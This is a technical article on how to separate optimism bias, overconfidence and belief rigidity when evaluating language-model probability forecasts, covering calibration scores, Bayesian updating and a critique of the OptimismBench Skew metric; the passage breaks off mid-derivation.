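# Distinguishing optimism bias, overconfidence and behavioural rigidity in language-model evaluations

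## Forecasts, confidence and belief revision in language models

People now ask language models to forecast whether a bill will pass, a treatment will help or a piece of code will run. Each forecast comes with a probability, which can be wrong in several ways that look much the same in ordinary use. It can be too high for outcomes that are good for the people concerned (optimism bias), closer to 0 or 1 than the model's record justifies (overconfidence), or unchanged when new evidence should have moved it (rigidity).

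A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Suppose one patches a bug and estimates an 80% chance that the patch works. The tests fail. The agent amends the patch and again estimates an 80% chance that it works.

A coding agent might give its patch an 80% chance of working, see it fail a test, and then give its second patch 80% as well. Optimism bias would explain this. An agent with this bias gives too much probability to outcomes the user wants, such as a working patch, so it would also underestimate the chance that the patch deletes somebody's data. Overconfidence would explain the estimates equally well. An overconfident agent gives 80% to things that happen half the time, including bad outcomes, so it would also be too sure that a colleague's patch is broken. If the agent is rigid, the first 80% may have been reasonable, but the second doesn't reflect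 what the failed test showed about where the bug is. It is also possible that the agent has none of these problems, because the failure revealed the real cause and 80% is the right estimate for the second patch. Two estimates and one failed test are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different repairs. One repair for overconfidence is recalibration, which means collecting the agent's past confidence estimates, checking how often the predicted outcome occurred at each level, and mapping new estimates onto the observed rates, so that a stated 80% becomes, say, 50%. Another is training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state at every step its confidence *c* that the whole task would succeed, and built the reward around 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.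 On average, that quantity is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success, so overstating confidence lowers it. In a text game of household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to under 0.12.

A recalibration map can fail to correct optimism bias. Suppose good outcomes given a probability of 80% happen 65% of the time, and bad outcomes given 80% happen 95% of the time. A map fitted to equal numbers of both would leave 80% unchanged, so both errors would remain. The correction has to take account of which outcomes are good. A map also fails to correct rigidity, because if a model repeats 80% despite new evidence, the map only turns that into a repeated 50%. Correcting rigidity requires changing how the model revises its forecasts in response to evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that defer too much to their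 users, trained models towards the revisions that probability theory requires given their own earlier estimates, and the errors in revision shrank.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a bug fix whose estimated chance of success was 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. A reviewing agent told to look for faults still gave 85%, but the patch failed. Estimates were too high across their 100 tasks, and they compared two remedies, the fault-finding prompt and plain recalibration. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for patches that worked and patches that didn't (11 and 12 points), and recalibration did better. With Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the prompt lowered estimates more for failing patches, so it seems to have added some real information,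 though neither gain was statistically significant. The best correction for estimates that are too high can therefore vary by model.

Words like "belief" and "confidence" come from the study of people and need a narrower sense here. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" for the probability estimates that a prompt draws out of a model. They treat these estimates as behavioural commitments and assume nothing about the model's inner states. If a model outputs 70% and later 95% with no evidence in between, the change is an error in its outputs, whatever its inner states.

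### Three ways to read a probability

Before it writes each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For free-form answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that a long answer doesn't score low just for being long. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes another method, in which the evaluator asks the model whether the answer it gave is true and reads the probability of the word "true". All these methods require access to the token probabilities, which commercial services may not provide, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes.

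An obvious alternative is verbalised confidence, the probability that a model states in words or numbers when asked. An evaluator can get it from any chatbot, but the model generates the stated number in the same way as any other text. To write "95", for example, it samples a 9 and then a 5 from its probabilities for each digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) treats the clustering of stated figures on a few values as a defect of the method, and proposes averaging over the digits the model might have written.

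Evaluators can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. If it answers "yes" in 14 runs out of 20, the estimate for "yes" is 70%. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Agreement across runs does not guarantee that the answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer in all 20 runs.

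These readings often disagree, partly because token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. "Concave lens" got a token score of 0.59 and "concave" got 0.82, though they are the same answer. The true-or-false method gave both 0.00.

The text before an answer affects its token score even more. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only what came before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether token scores or stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, which may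 partly explain why earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions. Stated confidence also tends to be higher than token confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), its average was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same items.

Repeated sampling is also problematic because a model that can describe a distribution may be unable to draw samples from it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model assigned a probability of 67.8% to "heads". It could correctly state the type and parameters of most of the distributions in their tests, and larger models sampled no better.

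Current models with reasoning switched on make more systematic errors. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six of them to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models had no random-number tool, four of the six always chose the likelier letter. The other two didn't choose it in 6 of 960 replies and 46 of 3,840. If a model treated its own forecasts this way, it would answer "yes" in 100 out of 100 runs when it thought the chance was 67%, and anyone who measured its confidence by counting answers would record complete certainty. Foster's probabilities came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this with their own forecasts, but it is a good reason not to assume that the frequency of an answer equals the model's estimate of how likely it is to be true.

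### Calibration, and errors with and without a sign

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 70% to each of ten events, its forecasts match the observed frequency when seven happen and are 20 points too high when only five do. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten independent events will see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time by chance. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to judge calibration reliably, and serious tests use hundreds of questions.

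In another example, five of the ten forecasts are 80% and five are 40%. Three of the five events in each group happen, a rate of 60%, so the 80% forecasts are 20 points too high and the 40% forecasts are 20 points too low. The average signed error is zero, but the average absolute error is 20 points.

The most common score in this field drops them. Expected calibration error sorts *N* forecasts into *M* bins by confidence, usually ten, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

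$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of forecasts in a bin, acc is the share that proved right and conf is the average confidence of all forecasts in the bin. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a model that is always 20 points overconfident gets the same score as one that is always 20 points underconfident. A signed error, such as average confidence minus accuracy, distinguishes the two, but lets opposite errors cancel.

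The sign of the error also depends on what it is defined to measure. A 40% forecast that something will happen is a 60% forecast that it won't. The five 40% forecasts therefore gave "no" a 60% chance, but "no" was correct only two times in five, so they too were overconfident by 20 points. The same ten forecasts thus show no lean towards "yes" and 20 points of overconfidence. If the events at 80% were good and the events at 40% were bad, the forecasts would also show 20 points of optimism.

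Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident can also depend on how its confidence is measured. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token score after the bare question was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, which looks like underconfidence. After the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20.

### How far a belief should move

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes. Rigidity concerns the change from one forecast to the next, and the usual standard for that is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*, the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, amounts to this:

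$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The coding agent from the earlier example might give 70% to the claim that the bug is in the login code. It changes the login code, and a test fails in a way that is four times as probable if the bug is somewhere else. The likelihood ratio for the claim is 1/4, so the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.58, which is a probability of 0.58 / 1.58, or about 37%. An agent that stays at 70% has ignored the test, one that goes to 60% has moved in the right direction but too little, and one that drops to 5% has overreacted.

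Percentage points are a poor measure of how much a belief has moved. If the agent had started at 95%, the same evidence would have reduced its odds from 19 to 4.75 and its belief to about 83%. That is a drop of 12 points, compared with 33 for the first agent, yet both updates are correct. Researchers therefore often use the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, so evidence of a given strength moves every belief by the same amount on this scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) plotted the change in models' log-odds against the change implied by the models' own likelihood ratios. Every model's slope was below the correct value of 1, but these were fairly small models with no training beyond text prediction, and the shortfall may be partly due to how improbable the evidence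 sentences were as text.

Such a test needs a likelihood ratio. Atwell and colleagues ask the model for it, along with the model's belief before and after the evidence, and check whether the answers are consistent. This works even when nobody knows the truth, but a model can pass with consistent answers that are all wrong. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, instead built artificial worlds of fictional proteins in which they could calculate the correct belief. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they had to revise without reasoning. Modern reasoning models gave the exact answer when a formula for it existed, and came close when none did if they had tools for running code. So when a current reasoning model fails to revise a forecast, the cause is probably not an inability to do the arithmetic. The model may have misestimated the strength of the evidence, or may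 not have treated the revision as a calculation.

### The stages of training

Chat models and agents are trained in several stages, any of which could in principle produce or worsen one of the errors. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue a document in almost any style but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

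Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of learning on a much smaller and more selective set of requests paired with good responses. The model learns from these examples to follow the format of a conversation and to answer requests.

In preference tuning, people, or a model standing in for them, judge which of two or more answers is better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Other versions train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Either way, the language model learns to produce answers that judges like, and judges may like a confident or cheerful tone for its own sake.

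Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes a batch of answers to one problem, the check scores each answer, and training raises the probability of those that score above the batch's average. A check that scores only the answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model's confidence is 55% or 99%.

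The simplest way to look for the effects of the training stages after pretraining is to compare a base model with its finished version. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two versions of six open models and found that the finished versions were worse calibrated. This comparison measures the combined effect of the later stages, and developers often mix or repeat stages and publish few details, so tracing an error to one stage usually takes a separate experiment.

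## Optimism bias as an error that depends on whether the outcome is good

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Sharot (2011), in *The Optimism Bias*, instead compared what a person expects with what then happens. A person is optimistic if their expectations are better than reality.

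Weinstein's students showed comparative optimism, which means expecting better outcomes for oneself than for other people. Sharot's definition describes absolute optimism, which means expecting better outcomes than actually occur. A person can have either without the other. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of company survive for five years. A founder who gives her own company a 60% chance and the others 40% is comparatively optimistic, though both forecasts are probably too low. A founder who gives every company 90%, including her own, isn't comparatively optimistic, but her forecasts are 20 points too high. Absolute optimism is the error that harms people who rely on a model's forecasts.

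*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for comparative optimism and 29 other biases. Each optimism test describes a good or bad situation that a manager could face at work. In separate requests, the model estimates how likely an unnamed person is to face it and how likely the model itself is to face it, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%. The score is essentially the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive when the model rates its own prospects as better. GPT-4o averaged 0.14, well below its 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

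The right score is hard to determine because a language model can't break a leg at work, so it may be correct to give itself a lower chance of doing so. Dividing by the larger answer also means that a gap of 10 percentage points scores 0.5 when the answers are 20% and 10%, but 0.11 when they are 90% and 80%. The test doesn't compare either answer with real events, so a model could get a positive score while being too pessimistic about everyone.

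### Valence bias and affirmation bias

Measuring absolute optimism takes two sets of questions, one naming good outcomes ("Will the patient recover?") and one naming bad outcomes ("Will the patient relapse?"). Let *f* be the forecast for a question, and let *o* be 1 if the named event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then *b*<sub>G</sub> is the mean of *f* − *o* over the questions about good outcomes, *b*<sub>B</sub> is the same mean for bad outcomes, and two errors follow from them:

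$$\text{valence bias}=\frac{b_G-b_B}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{affirmation bias}=\frac{b_G+b_B}{2}$$

Valence bias is the part of the error that changes sign when the outcome changes from good to bad. For good outcomes, it is positive if the model is optimistic and negative if the model is pessimistic. Affirmation bias is the part that stays the same, and it is positive for a model that gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions.

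The forecaster in the earlier example made 80% forecasts that came true 65% of the time for good outcomes and 95% of the time for bad ones, so *b*<sub>G</sub> is +15 points and *b*<sub>B</sub> is −15. The valence bias is 15 points and the affirmation bias is zero. A model that overestimates the probability of every named outcome by 10 points has an affirmation bias of 10 and no valence bias. Many models will probably have both. If *b*<sub>G</sub> is +12 and *b*<sub>B</sub> is +4, the valence bias is 4 and the affirmation bias is 8. An evaluator who asked only about good outcomes would mistake all 12 points for optimism.

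The test questions also need to include both likely and unlikely outcomes of each kind, good and bad. Suppose the good outcomes in a test happen 70% of the time and the bad ones 30%, and a model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The formula returns a valence bias of 20 points, but the model may only be overconfident about whatever is likely. In that case, it would look just as pessimistic on a test where the good outcomes were the unlikely ones.

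### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, household plans, health habits, public policy and projects at work, each vague enough that a sensible estimate could lie anywhere from 20% to 80%. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but finds some topics less familiar than others. A model gives the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student doesn't pass. The two numbers should add up to 100. The paper's score, called Skew, is the amount by which they exceed it:

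$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{good})+P(\text{bad})-100$$

Cho and Koshiyama label 14 of the 16 models optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. They label the other two pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Scores varied much less between languages than between models, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 7.2 points in a comparison of 17 models in six languages. Changing "a person" in the scenarios to "you" or "a close friend" moved estimates by less than 2 points in the two models they tested, so there was little sign of comparative optimism on the user's behalf.

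A control used fifteen further items that stated the base rate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average offset was 0.00. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to construct a probability for itself. That seems right, but the control doesn't show whether the distortion is optimism or affirmation bias, because both would disappear when the question states the answer.

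The formula itself is more informative, although the paper doesn't follow the algebra through. It treats P(good) and P(bad) identically, so if somebody relabelled every good outcome as bad and every bad one as good, no model's score would change. A measure of optimism can't have that property. Since exactly one outcome in each pair happens, the two outcomes add up to 100 when written as percentages, and subtracting them gives

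$$\text{Skew}=\bigl[P(\text{good})-o_G\bigr]+\bigl[P(\text{bad})-o_B\bigr]$$

The average of the right-hand side over all the scenarios is *b*<sub>G</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub>. Skew is therefore exactly twice the affirmation bias, however the scenarios turn out. Valence bias on the same pairs is a different quantity:

$$\text{valence bias}=\frac{P(\text{good})+\bigl[100-P(\text{bad})\bigr]}{2}-\text{percentage of good outcomes}$$

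The fraction is the midpoint between the model's direct estimate of success and the one implied by its estimate of failure.

A model that assigns a 95% probability to success and 5% to failure in every scenario has a Skew of zero, as does one that assigns 5% to success and 95% to failure. If 60% of the scenarios turned out well, the first model would be 35 points too optimistic and the second would be 55 points too pessimistic.

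An example from the paper has the same problem. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is 72 + 20 − 100 = −8, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as a pessimistic response, though they note that the model's average is positive. The 20% chance of not passing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the midpoint of the model's two estimates is 76%. That is 16 points too optimistic if 60% of such students pass and 14 points too pessimistic if 90% pass, but the Skew is −8 either way.

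Cho and Koshiyama also publish six models' average estimates of good and bad outcomes from a five-run pilot. They report the estimates as distances from 50. The table converts these distances into probabilities and adds the midpoint.

| Model | Mean P(good) | Mean P(bad) | Skew | Label in the paper | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | optimistic | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | optimistic | 49.4 |
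| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | optimistic | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | optimistic | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | optimistic | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | pessimistic | 47.3 |

The paper labels Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 "optimistic" because they give high probabilities to bad outcomes. Their estimates for good outcomes are slightly below 50. The paper also defines classical optimism as putting good outcomes above 50 and bad ones below, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six models fits this definition of optimism, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 both fit the definition of pessimism.

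All six models faced the same scenarios, so the unknown percentage of good outcomes cancels out when two midpoints are compared. On this measure, Gemini Pro 3.1 is if anything slightly more pessimistic than Sonnet 4.6. But a one-point gap in a small pilot is too little to rank them, especially since the paper excludes answers of exactly 50 as refusals, and models differ in how often they give them. The models seem to differ more in how they treat a named outcome than in how optimistic their forecasts are, since affirmation bias (half of Skew) spans more than 10 points across them, while the midpoints span only 5.

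Cho and Koshiyama deserve credit for publishing the two components, because nobody could check any of this without them. They also name the main pattern "compound overclaim" and say that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from inflating both estimates, not from directional optimism. Their paired questions are a very good test of affirmation bias because they need no outcomes. The problem is with the labels, and it also affects the paper's comparisons of base models with their chat versions, which use the same score.

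If a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, and it will buy bets at those prices, a bettor can profit whatever happens. Suppose the model gives 60% to success and 50% to failure. A bettor can charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on success and 50 cents for one that pays $1 on failure, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 in either case. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scored 15 models' forecasts of stock returns by the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee in this way. For a single pair of opposite outcomes, the profit per dollar staked is half the absolute value of Skew, so it is 5 cents in this example.

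Andrews and Sarkar state that forecasts can be coherent, leaving no guaranteed profit, without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their data, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence may help someone choose between models, but they can't use it to judge whether a model's forecasts are too optimistic.

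### Recommendations and opportunities

In a smaller pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama kept the formula but changed the question. When they asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, six of the seven models had negative scores, from about −13 to −70. When they asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, all seven had positive scores, from +16 to +42. Llama 3.3 70B scored +13.1 for probabilities, −69.6 for recommendations and +36.6 for significance. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are not consistently optimistic or pessimistic across tasks, and they advise users to test models on the kind of question those users will ask.

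The advice is sound, but the change of sign is weak evidence that optimism reversed. Llama's score for recommendations means its two ratings added up to about 30 out of 100, so on average it gave little support to either option. A cautious adviser would rate the action low and the alternative high, and would score close to zero. These ratings also need not add up to 100. In one scenario the options are to approve a bike-lane proposal as it stands or postpone it for further study, and a sensible adviser might dislike both and suggest changing the proposal. A business plan can likewise have large opportunities and large risks. A departure from 100 is necessarily an error only when the ratings are probabilities of opposite outcomes, which have to add up to 100.

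### How models treat the outcome that a question names

If Skew measures affirmation bias, other experiments should show a similar bias, and an early forecasting study seemed to. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) collected 1,007 forecasts from 12 models on 31 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The researchers suggest that this may be a machine version of acquiescence, the tendency of people answering surveys to agree with whatever the question proposes.

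The 12-point gap is large, but it comes from only 31 questions. If the forecasts were calibrated and averaged 57%, and the events were independent, 14 or fewer of the events would happen about one time in ten. Asking 12 models about the same events doesn't enlarge the sample of events. The study also didn't sort the questions into good and bad outcomes. If most of them asked about good outcomes, optimism would have produced the same gap.

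Later models don't show the same high average. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), by Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. With a plain prompt, the average forecast was 45%. Whether that is too high depends on how many of the questions resolved "yes", and forecasting questions often ask about things that don't happen. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, and only 12% of them resolved "yes". An average forecast of 45% on those questions would be 33 points too high. The 2025 study's questions also covered economic statistics and weather readings, which may resolve "yes" much more often, so the models' affirmation bias in that study could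 be large, small or negative.

A high average forecast on questions that mostly resolve "no" might also come from a lack of information. If a model has no information about a set of unlikely events and gives each a 40% chance, its forecasts will all be far too high. Asking about both the event and its opposite separates the two explanations. A consistent model that lacks information would give 40% to the event and 60% to its opposite, so its errors would cancel, while a model with affirmation bias would be too high on average across the two versions.

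The way a prompt frames the event also seems to affect forecasts. A second experiment in the 2025 study used the same 100 questions with longer prompts and two more models. One prompt told the model to rewrite the question as a statement that the event happens, give odds that the statement is true, and then consider other facts that would change those odds. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%. They averaged 38% with a prompt that asked for the historical frequency of similar events and the number of cases out of 100 in which the event would occur. Because the questions were the same, nearly all of the 12-point gap comes from how strongly the models favoured "yes", though refusals may account for a little of it. The first prompt also made forecasts significantly less accurate than the plain prompt did.

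Models lean in the opposite direction on simple yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees. In English, models answered "no" more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version, and four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" implied agreement. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it implies. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

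The English counts also fit a negative affirmation bias, meaning a tendency to reject the option that the question puts to the model. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version. When asked whether that option was right, it answered "yes" only 1,249 times. When asked whether it disagreed, a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so 1,476 times. GPT-4o and the other four models all endorsed the option less often in both of these versions than in the neutral one.

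The models were judging documents rather than forecasting, and they are now old. But a negative lean in some models wouldn't be surprising. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Cho and Koshiyama's scores, read as affirmation bias, also include both positive and negative values. An evaluator measuring optimism therefore can't subtract a fixed correction for affirmation bias, and has to measure that bias for each model and each style of question.

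### Why valence bias needs known outcomes

Paired questions give the midpoint of a model's estimates, but turning that into a valence bias requires the percentage of cases that went well. Invented scenarios have no such percentage, because the people in them, such as the student in the exam scenario, don't exist. Telling the model the true rate doesn't help, since models then repeat it. The evaluator has to know the outcome while the model doesn't, which in practice means using real events settled after the model's training data ends.

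In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) took 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and asked six models to forecast them without access to news. On the questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall rate of "yes" for every question would have scored about 0.216. Li and colleagues report large differences between topics, such as 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports for Claude Opus 4.1, but they don't separate good outcomes from bad ones. Even if they did, a Brier score squares the error, so it can't show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

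*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer because it keeps the sign of the error. It computes the average bias of three models separately for technology, geopolitics, economics, health, and science and environment. But topic is a poor proxy for whether an outcome is good. Health questions cover both new treatments and outbreaks, and a model that overestimated the probability of both would show a positive bias on health without being optimistic.

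*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on a politically charged question. Three models predicted the prices of prediction-market contracts on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would control a given place by a given date. Their week-ahead forecasts of Russian capture averaged 2.0 points above the price the market then reached. The gap grew to 3.4 points when the models also read English-language news, maps and traders' comments. Khandoga and colleagues reran the test asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture each place, and report that the wording didn't explain the gap.

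That lean towards overestimating Russian advances is optimistic from the Russian government's point of view and pessimistic from Ukraine's. Khandoga and colleagues trace most of the extra lean to the sources the models read, not to any preference for one kind of outcome. The market prices used as a reference also overestimated Russian captures, by 3.5 points relative to what happened. Measuring the models directly against events would have been difficult, because only 3 of the 65 contracts on territory resolved "yes".

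Scoring existing forecasts by valence would require labelling each question's outcome as good or bad for a stated group of people, preferably before looking at any forecasts. Many questions would have to be dropped. A football result, for example, is good for one set of supporters and bad for the other, and sports and cryptocurrency make up more than a quarter of Li and colleagues' later questions. Dropping questions makes bias harder to detect, because individual forecasting errors are large compared with any likely bias. With Brier scores around 0.19 and equal numbers of independent questions about good and bad outcomes, 1,500 questions would be enough to estimate a model's valence bias to within about 2.2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. With 500 questions the margin is 3.8 points, so the test could easily miss a bias of two or three points.

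## Overconfidence as certainty that exceeds accuracy

A forecaster that treats good and bad outcomes alike can still be too sure of its forecasts. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation means thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking that you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

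Language models overestimate their own accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer short factual questions and estimate how many it had got right. On one set of questions, its estimates averaged 78%, but its accuracy was 36%.

Overplacement is harder to demonstrate. Xu and colleagues told models to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate their scores in that role. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B were less confident as a randomly chosen person than as themselves, though their accuracy hardly changed. By Moore and Healy's definition this is overplacement, since the models rated themselves above someone who did about as well. Xu and colleagues call it underplacement because they subtract in the opposite order. But the other person was the same model playing a role. A real member of the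 public would probably get fewer of these questions right, so the lower estimate may be fair. Asking a model to predict its own score and another model's score on the same questions would be a better test.

The evidence for overprecision is much stronger. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate statistics such as the prevalence of a health condition, and to give a range for each that should have a 95% chance of containing the true figure. Depending on the model, the ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that ranges meant to be 99% certain contained the answer 65% of the time. Both teams fixed the coverage with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges need to be.

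Of the three errors, only overprecision can occur when no outcome is better than another. For example, a model can be too certain of its estimate of the Nile's length. Overestimation and overplacement concern performance, where success is normally the good outcome, so they overlap with optimism. Overprecision can even occur with pessimism, as when a student is certain that she failed an exam she passed.

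Most studies of models can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because they measure how confident the model is that a particular answer is right. If that confidence is too high, the model has both overestimated its performance on that question and been too certain. Moore and Healy criticise most research on people for the same problem. Their remedy is to ask people to estimate their score on a whole test and say how certain they are of that estimate. If a model is 95% confident that it got between 30 and 40 questions right out of 100, and it got 60, it underestimated its score and was probably also overprecise.

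### The direction of the error, and discrimination

Suppose a model answers *N* questions. Let *c*ᵢ be its confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two scores are useful alongside expected calibration error (ECE), the binned score from earlier:

$$\text{signed gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)$$

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

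The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. The table shows all three scores for invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
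| B | 50% on every answer | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A, lowered by 20 points | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Model A's confidence is higher than its accuracy and model B's is lower, but they have the same calibration error and even the same Brier score. Only the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the difference between them.

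The last column shows discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Subtracting 20 points from A's confidence in every answer makes it perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Checking 40 of them at random would catch about 12 mistakes. With model C, checking the 40 low-confidence answers would catch 24. A uniform shift can't produce that improvement because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

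The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. If the answers fall into groups, with *n*ₖ answers in group *k* that all have confidence *c*ₖ and are right a share *a*ₖ of the time, and *a* is the overall accuracy, then:

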